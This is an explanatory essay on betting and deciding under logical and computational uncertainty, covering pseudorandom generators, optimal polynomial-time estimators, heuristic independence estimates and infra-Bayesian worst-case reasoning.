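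These estimates cannot be too high on average, so the agent has to earn that much. To do so, it must nearly always bet when xₜ is below 1/2 and take the payment when xₜ is above 1/2. If xₜ alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, this policy earns 0.55 per step on average, whereas always betting or always taking the payment earns 0.5.

The theory also handles cases where the agent's choice can falsify its predictions about payoffs. Suppose the first option pays 1/2 for certain, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent can't consistently pick the better option, because whichever option it knows it will pick is the worse one. The inductive agent gets 0 every time it tries the second option. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a payoff of 1/2 is always right, so the agent eventually picks that option nearly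 all the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing power can meet their criterion. Such agents learn to earn at least l per step if some option always guarantees l, and they learn to value random and apparently random lotteries at their average payoff. When two of these agents play a game against each other, they can settle on many different outcomes, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

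These results also hold only in the long run. An agent that meets the criterion need not start by treating remote digits of π as even bets, and it considers only the reward from its present decision, not the effect on later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues add that no theory could give the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture in practice. Their agent must also keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, and it can lose at most 1 unit of reward on a failed test before the next decision arrives. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing for a reasoner that faces a decision only once or could not recover from a failed test.

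## When a hard calculation behaves like a coin toss

Cryptographers need to know when an opponent with limited computing power can predict the result of a fixed calculation no better than a coin toss. Their answer makes probability depend on how much computing power the opponent has. It can justify exact odds on facts that are already logically determined, provided that each fact belongs to a large family of similar ones.

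### A generator with a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. The seed determines the output, so the output contains no more randomness than the seed. The generator is secure if no fast program can distinguish its output from coin tosses.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define this with tests. A test D reads a string and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage against a generator G is

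| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] |,

where s is a random seed and u is a string of coin tosses as long as G's output. A test that outputs 1 for 53 per cent of generated strings and 50 per cent of coin-toss strings has an advantage of 0.03. If no test within a given computing budget has an advantage above some tiny ε, the two kinds of string are computationally indistinguishable at that budget.

Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this holds exactly when no fast program can guess the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably more than half the time. One direction is easy to show. If a program guessed bit 257 correctly for 53 per cent of seeds, a test could run that program and output 1 whenever the guess was right. With coin tosses, the test would output 1 half the time, so its advantage would be 0.03.

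A generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. A reasoner has its code and the first 256 bits of one output, and must bet on bit 257. There are 2^128 possible seeds, and each wrong one has about a 2^−256 chance of matching all 256 bits, so almost certainly only the true seed fits. The code and those 256 bits therefore determine bit 257, and the reasoner's uncertainty about it is purely logical.

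How uncertain the reasoner should be depends on how much computation it can do. Assume that testing a seed takes a million operations and that no method beats trying seeds one by one. With the 2 × 10^31 operations that Lloyd allows for all computers built up to about 2001, the reasoner could test 2 × 10^25 seeds, about 6 in every 100 trillion. It would guess bit 257 correctly with probability of about 1/2 + 3 × 10^−14. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer at the physical limit could test every seed in under a microsecond and be certain of the bit.

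If bit 257 is 1, a program that always guesses 1 gets it right with almost no computation. But the same program would be wrong for about half of all seeds, and no computation within the smaller budget can show which half contains the true seed. A probability of 1/2 is reasonable because the generator could have produced a huge number of strings, and no method within that budget does noticeably better across all of them.

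Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, since a proof would also show that P and NP differ, so programmers rely on strong candidates. JAX, a machine learning library, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). Language models also use such generators to choose each word. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) points out that the seed, the inputs and the numerical operations together determine the whole text.

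### The best odds an efficient program can give

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) extends the idea from even bets to odds of any size. In its example, a car passes with 7614829 on its number plate, and a friend offers 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, which gives a probability of about 6 per cent here. At that probability, accepting the bet loses money on average, since 0.06 × 10 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.34. But quick mental arithmetic shows that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide the number, and primes are 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 = 3.75 times as common among such numbers. This raises the probability to about 22 per cent, and the bet now gains about 1.4 on average.

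Someone who went on to rule out every prime divisor below 271 would put the probability that 7614829 is prime at over 60 per cent. Dividing by 271 would then reduce it to zero, because the number is 271 × 28099. Each figure was reasonable given the checking done by that point.

Kosoy's definition makes this sense of "reasonable" exact. Take a class of yes-or-no questions with a probability distribution over the questions x of each size k. Let f(x) be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator is a program P that runs in polynomial time and outputs a number for each question. It is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

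E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

Here E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every fixed c.

Scoring by squared error rewards accurate probabilities. For example, if half the answers are yes and a program cannot tell which, always reporting a probability q of yes gives an average squared error of 1/4 + (q − 1/2)², which is smallest when q is 1/2.

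For some classes of questions, no efficient program can do better than a coin toss. A one-way function is quick to compute but hard to invert. Given its output for a random input, no fast program has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is a long-standing candidate. Some one-way functions have a hard-core bit, which is easy to compute from the input, but guessing it from the output better than chance is as hard as recovering the whole input. Kosoy proves that always reporting 1/2 is an optimal estimator for questions about such bits.

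Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. They are calibrated, except perhaps at odds that they very rarely give. Their estimates for mutually exclusive claims add as probabilities do. Any two optimal estimators for the same class differ only slightly on average, so once the class and the budget are fixed, the odds depend little on personal opinion. Like the theorems on logical induction, though, these results hold in a limit, here as the questions grow larger.

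Kosoy also constructs such estimators, with a looser allowance for ε(k), for any class in which a program can generate random questions together with their answers. For example, someone who multiplies two primes to create a factoring question already knows the answer. The estimator collects many solved examples and runs every sufficiently short program on them under a time limit. It then applies the program with the smallest squared error to the new question.

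### One-way functions and universal prediction

An optimal estimator applies to only one class of questions. A more ambitious goal is a single fast method that gives the right odds for any sequence a fast program might have produced, even when the program is unknown.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira make this precise. An unknown program, at most s bits long, tosses coins and takes at most t steps to produce a sequence of blocks. The predictor sees the blocks so far and outputs a random guess at the next one. It succeeds if the probabilities of its guesses are within ε of the next block's true probabilities, given the blocks so far. For every such program, it must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

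Whether fast methods can predict this well depends on whether one-way functions exist. The link goes back to Impagliazzo and Levin's *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (1990). *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states their theorem for a closely related task. A fast program M turns random bits r into an output M(r). The task is to read M(r) and produce bits r′ with the same probabilities that r has given that output. Fast programs can do this for every M, to any reasonable accuracy and for infinitely many input lengths, if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

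Anyone who could perform this task could also predict how a sequence continues from its start. They would find random bits that M might have used to produce the start, run M on those bits and read off the continuation. One-way functions are an obstacle because M could itself be a one-way function f, and finding suitable bits from its output would then mean inverting f.

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) adds another equivalent condition, which concerns the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a polynomial time limit. Universal prediction is infeasible exactly when every fast method gets this length wrong for at least a small but noticeable share of random strings. In that case, a reasoner that sees no pattern in its data has no general, fast way to find out whether a short program produced the data.

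Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. If they do, no fast method can match the ideal odds for every sequence. Goldberg and colleagues add that the success of machine learning isn't evidence against this, because nobody has shown that practical systems can learn everything a small circuit could compute.

Falling short of the ideal odds need not harm a reasoner that maximises expected value. In the 128-bit example, the ideal odds for bit 257 are 0 or 1, but a reasoner with little computing power can still use 1/2, the best odds available to it, because it knows which generator produced the string. Impagliazzo and Levin's theorem rules out a fast method that works equally well without that knowledge.

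### Noise and structure for a limited observer

A reasoner that cannot predict a calculation would like to know whether further study would help. Finzi and colleagues separate what a limited observer can learn about its data from what remains noise at its budget. Let X be a random string of n bits. A model P is a program that can generate strings and calculate their probabilities within a time limit T. The best model is the one that minimises

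(length of P in bits) + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode X using the model's probabilities. For the best model, Finzi and colleagues call the program's length the epiplexity of X and the second term the time-bounded entropy of X.

A string that alternates between 0 and 1, with a random starting bit, has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator resembles coin tosses on both measures. With a polynomial time limit, an n-bit output has time-bounded entropy between n − 2 − nε and n + c, and epiplexity of at most c + nε, where c is a constant and ε is the largest advantage any fast test has in telling the output from coin tosses. If a fast model could encode the output in noticeably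 fewer than n bits, a test could use the length of the code to tell the two apart.

Ordinary entropy ignores computing time and equals the length of the seed. In the earlier example that is 128 bits, but an observer that cannot search the seeds faces about a million bits of noise.

An observer with limited computation cannot forecast the exact state of a simulated chaotic system far ahead, but it can learn how often the system visits each region of its state space. The same may be true of the climate model that is too large to run. A reasoner might learn enough from smaller runs to estimate the model's average temperature, but still be unable to predict its weather for a particular day in 2080.

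These measures depend on whether the analyst treats X as one of many possible outputs or considers it alone. If X is the generator's output for a random seed, an observer with limited computation finds a million bits of noise. If X is one particular output, a model can include the seed that produced it. That model is only 128 bits longer than the generator's code, and no entropy remains.

### Estimates that presume independence

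Mathematicians often estimate a quantity without any solved examples, by reasoning about how it is built. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study a principle behind many such estimates. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to predict what AI systems will do. When nobody knows of any link between two quantities X and Y, the principle takes

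E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

as the default estimate, to be revised if a link turns up.

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, and the total would grow without limit. But the two are related in known ways. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Correcting for all these relationships raises the estimate by about 30 per cent, and the result seems to agree with actual counts.

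The principle can also give odds on a single fact. SHA-256 is a widely used function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. If each output bit behaves like an independent coin toss, and different inputs behave independently too, the probability is

1 − (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256) ≈ 1 − 1/e,

or about 63 per cent. Sampling could not realistically answer this question, because any particular input has only a 2^−256 chance of producing all zeros.

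However, the same reasoning predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Christiano and colleagues accept that their probabilities cover only the uncertainty that remains if the independence assumptions are right. The probabilities leave out the possibility that someone will find a new link between the things assumed to be independent, and they aren't guaranteed to be calibrated.

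To formalise the method, they define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and outputs a best guess. Its guesses should add up as expected values do and be consistent with proofs. It should also ignore irrelevant arguments and treat quantities as independent unless an argument suggests a link. They knew of no estimator with all these properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

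A simple estimate can be wrong even for a small circuit. Christiano and colleagues describe a circuit with three yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 for two of the eight possible combinations. Treating all its intermediate values as independent gives a probability of 30/64 instead of 1/4, because two of those values depend on the same input. In large circuits, such links could be much harder to find. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) discusses a reason for optimism, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For circuits, this would mean that very surprising behaviour has a short explanation, though a reasoner would still have to find it before its deadline.

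ARC has since had more success with neural networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it. The method starts with the probability distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, tracking averages, correlations and sometimes more complex relationships.

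Sampling takes about n²/ε² steps to reach a typical error of ε in a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers. Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs about n/ε² steps if ε is no larger than about 1/n and the units apply polynomial functions. They also tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, where the units applied a different, more common function. In some cases it was over 100 times as efficient as sampling.

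The proof covers the average error over random choices of weights, so it guarantees nothing about any particular network. Training also changes the weights, which could create links that are rare in random networks. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* conjectures more broadly that, for any network design and any degree of precision, some method of this kind at least matches sampling, but again only on average over random networks of that design.

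### Choosing a comparison class

The best-supported odds in these theories come from comparing a question with many others. For bit 257, the comparison class is the outputs for all 2^128 seeds, and for the number plate it is the numbers of about the same size that have no small factors. In cases like these, the odds match the frequencies, and nobody with the same computing budget can noticeably improve on them. The uncertainty is logical, but it is still risk in Knight's sense, so a reasoner can maximise expected value as it would at a roulette wheel.

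Simulations can provide such classes too. If analysts run an energy model on randomly drawn combinations of parameters, the results give calibrated odds for another combination drawn the same way.

Kosoy proves that the approach fails when there is only one question of each size. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as a program that always answers 0 and another that always answers 1. One of these programs is exactly right about each question, so the estimator must come within a negligible error of the right answer every time. If no fast program can answer the questions outright, no estimator for them is optimal. When there are many questions of each size, neither constant answer is right about all of them, so odds in between can be the best available.

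The famous conjecture that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) may be a question of this solitary kind. Kosoy doubts that there are meaningful odds for it. A calculation of known length can settle a bet on whether 7614829 is prime, but nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet on odd perfect numbers, or whether it could be settled at all.

Other questions belong to several classes. This is harmless when one class contains another, because the narrower class reflects everything the wider one does and more. For example, the class of numbers of a given size with no small factors reflects both their size and their lack of small factors. The difficulty arises when neither class contains the other and their odds differ.

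In the 17th century, Pierre de Fermat studied numbers of the form 2^(2^n) + 1. For n from 0 to 4 these are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, which are all prime, and Fermat believed that the later ones were too. The next is 4,294,967,297. Someone with no time to look for its factors could estimate the chance that it is prime from numbers of a similar size, or from the earlier numbers in the series. For the estimate from the series, the table uses Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of (s + 1)/(s + 2) that the next case is a success after s successes and no failures.

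| Comparison class | Probability that 65,537 is prime | Probability that 4,294,967,297 is prime |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of similar size that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide | 34% | 17% |
| Earlier numbers in Fermat's series | 83% | 86% |
| Correct answer | Prime | Not prime (641 × 6,700,417) |

Forecasting from the series worked better than forecasting from size for 65,537, but worse for the next number in the series, 4,294,967,297, which Leonhard Euler factored in 1732. No other number of similar size is in the series, so there is no frequency of primes for the overlap between the two classes. If the earlier bet A were on 4,294,967,297 being prime, a reasoner would prefer it to the sure payment B only if it put the probability above 0.55. It would therefore take the bet if it relied on the series and refuse it if it relied on size.

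The odds based on size are not clearly better founded than those based on the series, even though they rest on a theorem about all large numbers and the series had only five known members. The theorem describes typical numbers, and this one is unusual. Algebra shows that each of its prime factors must be one more than a multiple of 64, which rules out every prime below 193. That fact alone raises the odds based on size from 17 to about 42 per cent, so the figure depends on which facts the reasoner happens to have noticed.

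If we could choose any class we liked, we could justify almost anything. For example, number theorists often model the primes as a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x, then correct the model by requiring the set to share some proven property of the primes. Christiano and colleagues warn that if any property is allowed, the model can support any conclusion.

For example, one property is that between 10,000 and 10,100, the set either matches the primes exactly or contains no twin pair. The primes have this property because they match themselves. A random set almost never matches them exactly, so nearly all random sets with the property have no twin pair in that range. The corrected model therefore makes it almost certain that the range contains no twin primes, although 10,007 and 10,009 are both prime. This property is obviously rigged, but Christiano and colleagues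 had no precise rule for separating rigged corrections from legitimate ones.

A single run of a new world model can raise the same problem even when nobody is trying to rig the odds. A reasoner might have written a detailed simulation of an economy transformed by some new technology, and have to act before it can run the simulation. Simplified versions, which are quick to run, end in collapse 20 per cent of the time. Detailed simulations of other economies, which it ran earlier, ended in collapse 70 per cent of the time. The new simulation resembles both groups, but the two frequencies are compatible with any probability of collapse from 0 to 1 for simulations that share the features of both.

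Running more of the simplified versions could estimate the 20 per cent figure to many decimal places, but it would not make those versions any more like the full simulation. The reasoner could average the two figures, but it would need a weight for each class, and the frequencies within the classes do not determine those weights.

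## The case that limits on computation bring back deep uncertainty

A reasoner whose simulation resembles two groups of simulations, with collapse rates of 20 and 70 per cent, could weight the groups and combine the rates into a single probability. Learning theorists have a more general reason to distrust such a probability. The theorems showing that a Bayesian will learn from its mistakes assume that one of its hypotheses is exactly right, and a reasoner that is part of the world it studies can hardly ever meet that condition. Vanessa Kosoy and the mathematician Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to address this problem. The theory uses credal sets as hypotheses and maxmin as its rule of choice.

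### Why the true model is missing

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the reasoner can represent. The main obstacle to meeting it is the amount of computation required. A Bayesian reasoner has to work out what its hypotheses predict before it can compare them with what it observes. If it can perform 10^30 steps a day and divides them equally among a thousand hypotheses, each gets 10^27. A rival with the same hardware can use 10^30 steps a day, so none of the hypotheses can reproduce the rival step by step, let alone a world that contains the rival, the reasoner itself and everything else.

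In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy said that Bayesians "have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They give probability only to hypotheses that they have enough computing power to run, so they are wrongly certain that they could simulate the world.

Brittany Gelb sets out the same argument in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). One reader objected that a learner can find out whether a hypothesis is true without running it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair of points is linked, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is linked. Nobody knows a fast way to calculate either number for large networks. But the learner can find out which one the function returns by submitting 50 points with every pair linked. The answer will be 50 in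 the first case and 1 in the second.

The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no list of hypotheses anyone could write down and feasibly learn from would include an exact description of the universe. The learner in the example also remains logically uncertain, because it now knows which function it has but still can't, in general, work out the function's value for large networks.

### Players who have to model each other

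Realizability is especially hard in games. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other will show the same side forever, but doesn't know which side. After one round, each is certain what the other will show next and chooses the side that would win. If both started with heads, Alice shows heads again and Bob switches to tails. Alice has now seen something she gave probability 0, and Bayes's rule doesn't determine what she should believe next.

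The best reply to a player who never switches may involve switching. Each player's list of possible opponents left out players who choose their best reply to such a list. Adding these replies might not be enough, because the best replies to the longer list might be missing from it too. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the grain-of-truth problem, which is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who spread their beliefs over that class.

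Some small classes have this property. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Kalai and Lehrer considered a repeated version in which each player cooperates until a round they have chosen, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the other to defect from round 10 may do best to defect from round 9, and that strategy is also in the class.

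*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem for a class that includes every computable strategy. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give some output, even if the program consults the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about which of the program's two outputs is more likely and then produces the other one. The oracle answers at random with equal chances, which makes the two outputs equally likely, so neither answer is wrong. Players with access to such an oracle can hold consistent beliefs about one another, and Wyeth and colleagues show that they can learn to play almost as well as possible against each other, even in a game whose rules they don't know at first.

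No machine could run these strategies exactly. They are limit-computable, which means a program can produce approximations that converge on the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the latest one is. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), an earlier version of the solution, describes itself as "purely theoretical" but says that computable approximations exist. Kosoy and Pathak still count the problem as open because they want a general and natural class that includes its own learners. When players have limited computing power, at least one will usually face an opponent that its hypotheses don't include.

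### What a Bayesian loses when all its hypotheses are false

A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that a Bayesian's predictions will converge on the right ones if it gives the true hypothesis any probability above zero. The guarantee does not apply if the true hypothesis is missing from the ones it considers. What happens then depends on how the truth differs from those hypotheses.

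Gelb's example is a learner who assumes that a sequence of heads and tails comes from a coin with some fixed bias, and considers every bias equally likely. If heads and tails simply alternate, the learner's probability for heads settles at 1/2, which is a tolerable approximation. But suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, with each run twice as long as the last. After the run of 16 heads, the learner has seen 21 heads in 31 tosses, and Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 tosses are all tails. After every switch, the learner favours the wrong side for about the first third of the new run.

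That learner could do better by considering runs. The next case is harder to repair, because a process too complex for the learner to model produces the even-numbered bits of the sequence, counting from 0. Each odd-numbered bit copies the one before it. The learner starts with two complete models of the sequence and considers them equally likely. The process then happens to produce a long stretch of 1s.

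| | Probability that the even bit is 1 | Probability that the odd bit copies it | Probability of the pair 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.594 |

Each pair multiplies the odds in favour of model B by 0.594/0.5, or about 1.19. After 100 pairs, the learner assigns B about 30 million times the probability of A. It therefore assigns a probability of only about 0.6 to copying at the next odd bit, although copying has never failed. It would sell a ticket that pays $1 if the bit is copied for 65 cents, and lose 35 cents every time. Each 0 among the even bits greatly reduces the odds in favour of B, but the learner continues to favour B, the wrong model, as long as fewer than about 3.7 per cent of the even bits are 0.

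A Bayesian still has one guarantee, whatever the truth is. If we score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the Bayesian's total score falls short of its best model's by at most a fixed amount. Here the Bayesian forecasts almost as well as B. But B is ahead because of the even bits, so the guarantee doesn't help a learner who has to bet on the odd ones.

Adding a third model, with 0.99 for the even bits and exact copying, would solve this case. The general problem remains, because a complete model needs probabilities for everything, and errors about the complicated part can cancel out its success on the simple part.

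### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A partial hypothesis about the same sequence could state that odd bits copy the ones before them and leave the even bits entirely open. In symbols, it is the set

M = { p : p(bit 2k+1 equals bit 2k) = 1 for every k }.

The set of distributions that make copying certain is convex, because any mixture of two such distributions also makes copying certain. The set contains the true process no matter what produces the even bits, even if they record which programs halt, something no program can compute.

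Filan asked Kosoy why a Bayesian could not average over such a set. She replied that any average is a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the even bits. If the average treats them as fair coin tosses, for example, it is the same as model A, and the learner can again lose confidence in copying when A predicts the even bits badly.

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, shows that a learner can use partial hypotheses directly. Given an endless list of them, one forecasting method converges, with probability 1, on every true hypothesis in the list. In the example, the probability it gives to the next odd bit being a copy tends to 1, as does the probability for an odd bit any fixed distance ahead. This holds even if the process behind the even bits reacts to the forecasts. Learning theorists already had methods for forecasters who specialise in certain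 bits, but Kosoy's theorem covers many other kinds of partial knowledge. Suppose a sensor has three possible readings and gives a random one 30 per cent of the time. The hypothesis "each reading has a probability of at least 0.1" is true whatever the sensor is pointing at.

The method adapts the market from logical induction. Each partial hypothesis has gamblers whose bets are profitable if it is true, and these bets push the forecasts towards it.

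At every stage, though, Kosoy's forecaster produces a single ordinary probability distribution, so partial hypotheses don't by themselves require imprecise credences. There is good reason to trust the forecaster's probabilities for the odd bits but no reason to trust those for the even bits. The argument for choosing the option with the best worst case therefore arises when a decision depends on the even bits.

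### Choosing by the worst case

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study a learner that chooses an action in each round, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M gives a credal set of outcomes, M(a), for each action a. The environment can pick any distribution from that set, pick a different one next time, and base its choice on everything the learner has done so far. The value of an action is its lowest expected reward,

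v(a) = min { E_p[reward] : p in M(a) },

and the best worst-case value, V, is the highest v(a) over all actions.

Suppose the learner in the bit example can take a guaranteed reward of 0.3, bet on copying for a reward of 0.8 if it holds, or bet that the next even bit is 1 for a reward of 1 if it is. Under the partial hypothesis, these options have values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0, so maxmin selects the bet on copying, and V is 0.8.

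Appel and Kosoy measure regret against V. Over T rounds it is

T × V − expected total reward,

in the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. A learner that earns 780 over 1,000 rounds while it discovers the copying rule therefore has a shortfall of 20. If the even bits all turn out to be 1, someone who bet on them every time would have earned 1,000, but that doesn't count against the learner.

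This benchmark is lenient because regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a task, according to a theorem Appel and Kosoy cite. The learner can do better than V when several partial hypotheses are true, because its average reward must approach the highest of their values. For example, if "every even bit is 1" is also on the list and true, the learner has to find and use it.

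For repeated tasks with a fixed number of states and actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent can limit its regret to growing about as fast as √T. The theorems on logical induction give no definite rate, but Appel and Kosoy's method may take too long to run. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities are good enough to describe a household robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but the behaviour of the people around it calls for a set of distributions, partly because they may react to what the robot did before.

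A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the best true hypothesis on the list. If the true hypotheses barely constrain the rewards, V will be close to the worst possible reward. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's series of introductory essays, describes one way to get useful hypotheses, which is to group the states of a detailed model into a few coarse ones and use a range of probabilities for moves between them. A reasoner could then ignore the fine detail and still have a guarantee that applies to the full model. No one has proven that a manageable list would contain hypotheses that are both true and informative about the real world.

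A reasoner may also be unsure which partial hypothesis is true. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to combine such hypotheses. Suppose an action has a worst-case value of 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under another. If the reasoner can justify giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, the action is worth 0.5. If it has no grounds for any probabilities, it merges the two sets, and the action is worth 0.2. Infra-Bayesianism therefore uses worst cases only where the reasoner can't justify probabilities.

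#### Updating without abandoning the plan

Learning from an observation is harder with credal sets than with a single distribution. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel and Kosoy, 2020) gives an example in which a reasoner that doesn't know which of two environments it is in sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails".

- In the first, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
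- In the second, it gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says. On heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly best, so the plans differ only in what to say on heads. The table shows each plan's expected reward before the toss.

| Answer on heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
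| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The reasoner should plan to say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads, and the reasoner updates each distribution separately and ignores what would have happened if the coin had landed tails. Saying "heads" then earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while saying "tails" earns 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the reasoner no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

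Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by recording the reward the reasoner expected from events that did not happen. Tails contributed 0.5 to the plan's value in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. After updating, the reasoner adds these amounts back and weights the value from heads by its probability of 1/2, which reproduces the table. Each member of the reasoner's set is now a scaled-down probability distribution plus a fixed amount, whereas a credal set contains only probability distributions. When every set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

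Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind. It handles only small problems with no changing state. In a test environment with deep uncertainty, its worst-case regret was lower than that of ordinary learners. Because the agent optimises worst-case performance, the test confirms that the method works as designed but doesn't show that one should optimise worst-case performance.

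### Whether a Bayesian must lose

Gelb also argues that a bookmaker can exploit a Bayesian whose hypotheses leave out the truth. In Gelb's example, Bob plays against Omega, who is very good at predicting both the correct answers and what Bob will say. There are two yes-or-no questions, and Bob considers all four combinations of answers equally likely. Omega asks Bob one of the questions. Bob gains $1.10 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and can refuse to answer.

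Bob expects to be right half the time. That gives him an expected gain of 5 cents, so he answers. But whenever there is a question that Bob will get wrong, Omega asks it. Bob has the right answer to both questions only a quarter of the time, so on average each round brings him

0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also considers the four combinations equally likely, but her credal set allows Omega's choice of question to depend on the combination in any way. Whatever answers she plans to give, some distribution in the set gives her an expected loss of 47.5 cents. Refusing has an expected value of 0 under every distribution in the set, so she refuses.

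Gelb calls Bob's position a Dutch book, with a guaranteed loss. That is too strong for a single round, since Bob wins a quarter of the time. Over many independent rounds he is almost certain to lose overall, but only if he keeps betting the same way. A Bayesian who had lost three quarters of his bets could learn to stop, provided he had initially given some probability to a hypothesis under which he loses that often.

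The argument also works only if Bob believes that Omega's choice of question doesn't depend on his planned answers. If he instead believed that Omega looks for a question he will get wrong, he would put his chance of winning at 1/4 and refuse, while still assigning a single probability to each outcome of each plan. Gelb anticipates that Bob might escape the argument by supposing that his answer influences the true one, and objects that this is an odd view of causes. But Bob only has to suppose that Omega's question depends on a prediction of his answer, which it does, and he can consider that possibility without simulating Omega.

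Omega must also be able to predict everything Bob does. If Bob answers by tossing a coin after he hears the question, he is right half the time whatever Omega has asked, and gains 5 cents a round on average. Diffractor and Vanessa avoid assuming that a reasoner has a coin the rest of the world can't read, and a program running on someone else's hardware may well lack one.

Finally, Omega knows more than Bob does. As Hacking said of Savage's gambler, losing to a better-informed bookmaker does not prove irrationality. The example does show that a bettor can lose money by leaving out a hypothesis, and that Ingrid is safe without having to think of it. But her safety costs her money when Omega is harmless. If Omega picks questions at random, Bob earns 5 cents a round and Ingrid earns nothing.

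### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A hypothesis may also be missing because the reasoner has never thought of it. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) quotes a comparison with someone at a poker table who doesn't know the rules, what is in a deck, or even what a card game is. Such a person would do better to find out what can happen than to start assigning probabilities.

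The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have studied how people should reason when their awareness grows in this way. They argue against the rule of keeping the ratios between one's old credences when adding a new possibility. Suppose an engineer sees heavy traffic from a server at night and gives a break-in a probability of 0.8. A colleague then mentions automatic backups, which the engineer had never considered. Backups would explain the traffic without a break-in, so the engineer should no longer favour a break-in over no break-in by 4 to 1, even though nobody has learned anything new about the server.

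A cautious reasoner could set aside some credence for "something I haven't thought of". But it can't work out what that hypothesis predicts, so it can't properly update that credence or calculate what its options are worth. Suppose it gives the unlisted possibilities a credence of 0.1. Option A is worth 20 if one of the listed hypotheses is true, and anything from −100 to 100 if none is, so its expected value is between 8 and 28. Option B is worth 10 either way. The reasoner would choose B under maxmin and A under minimax regret, and could choose either under maximality.

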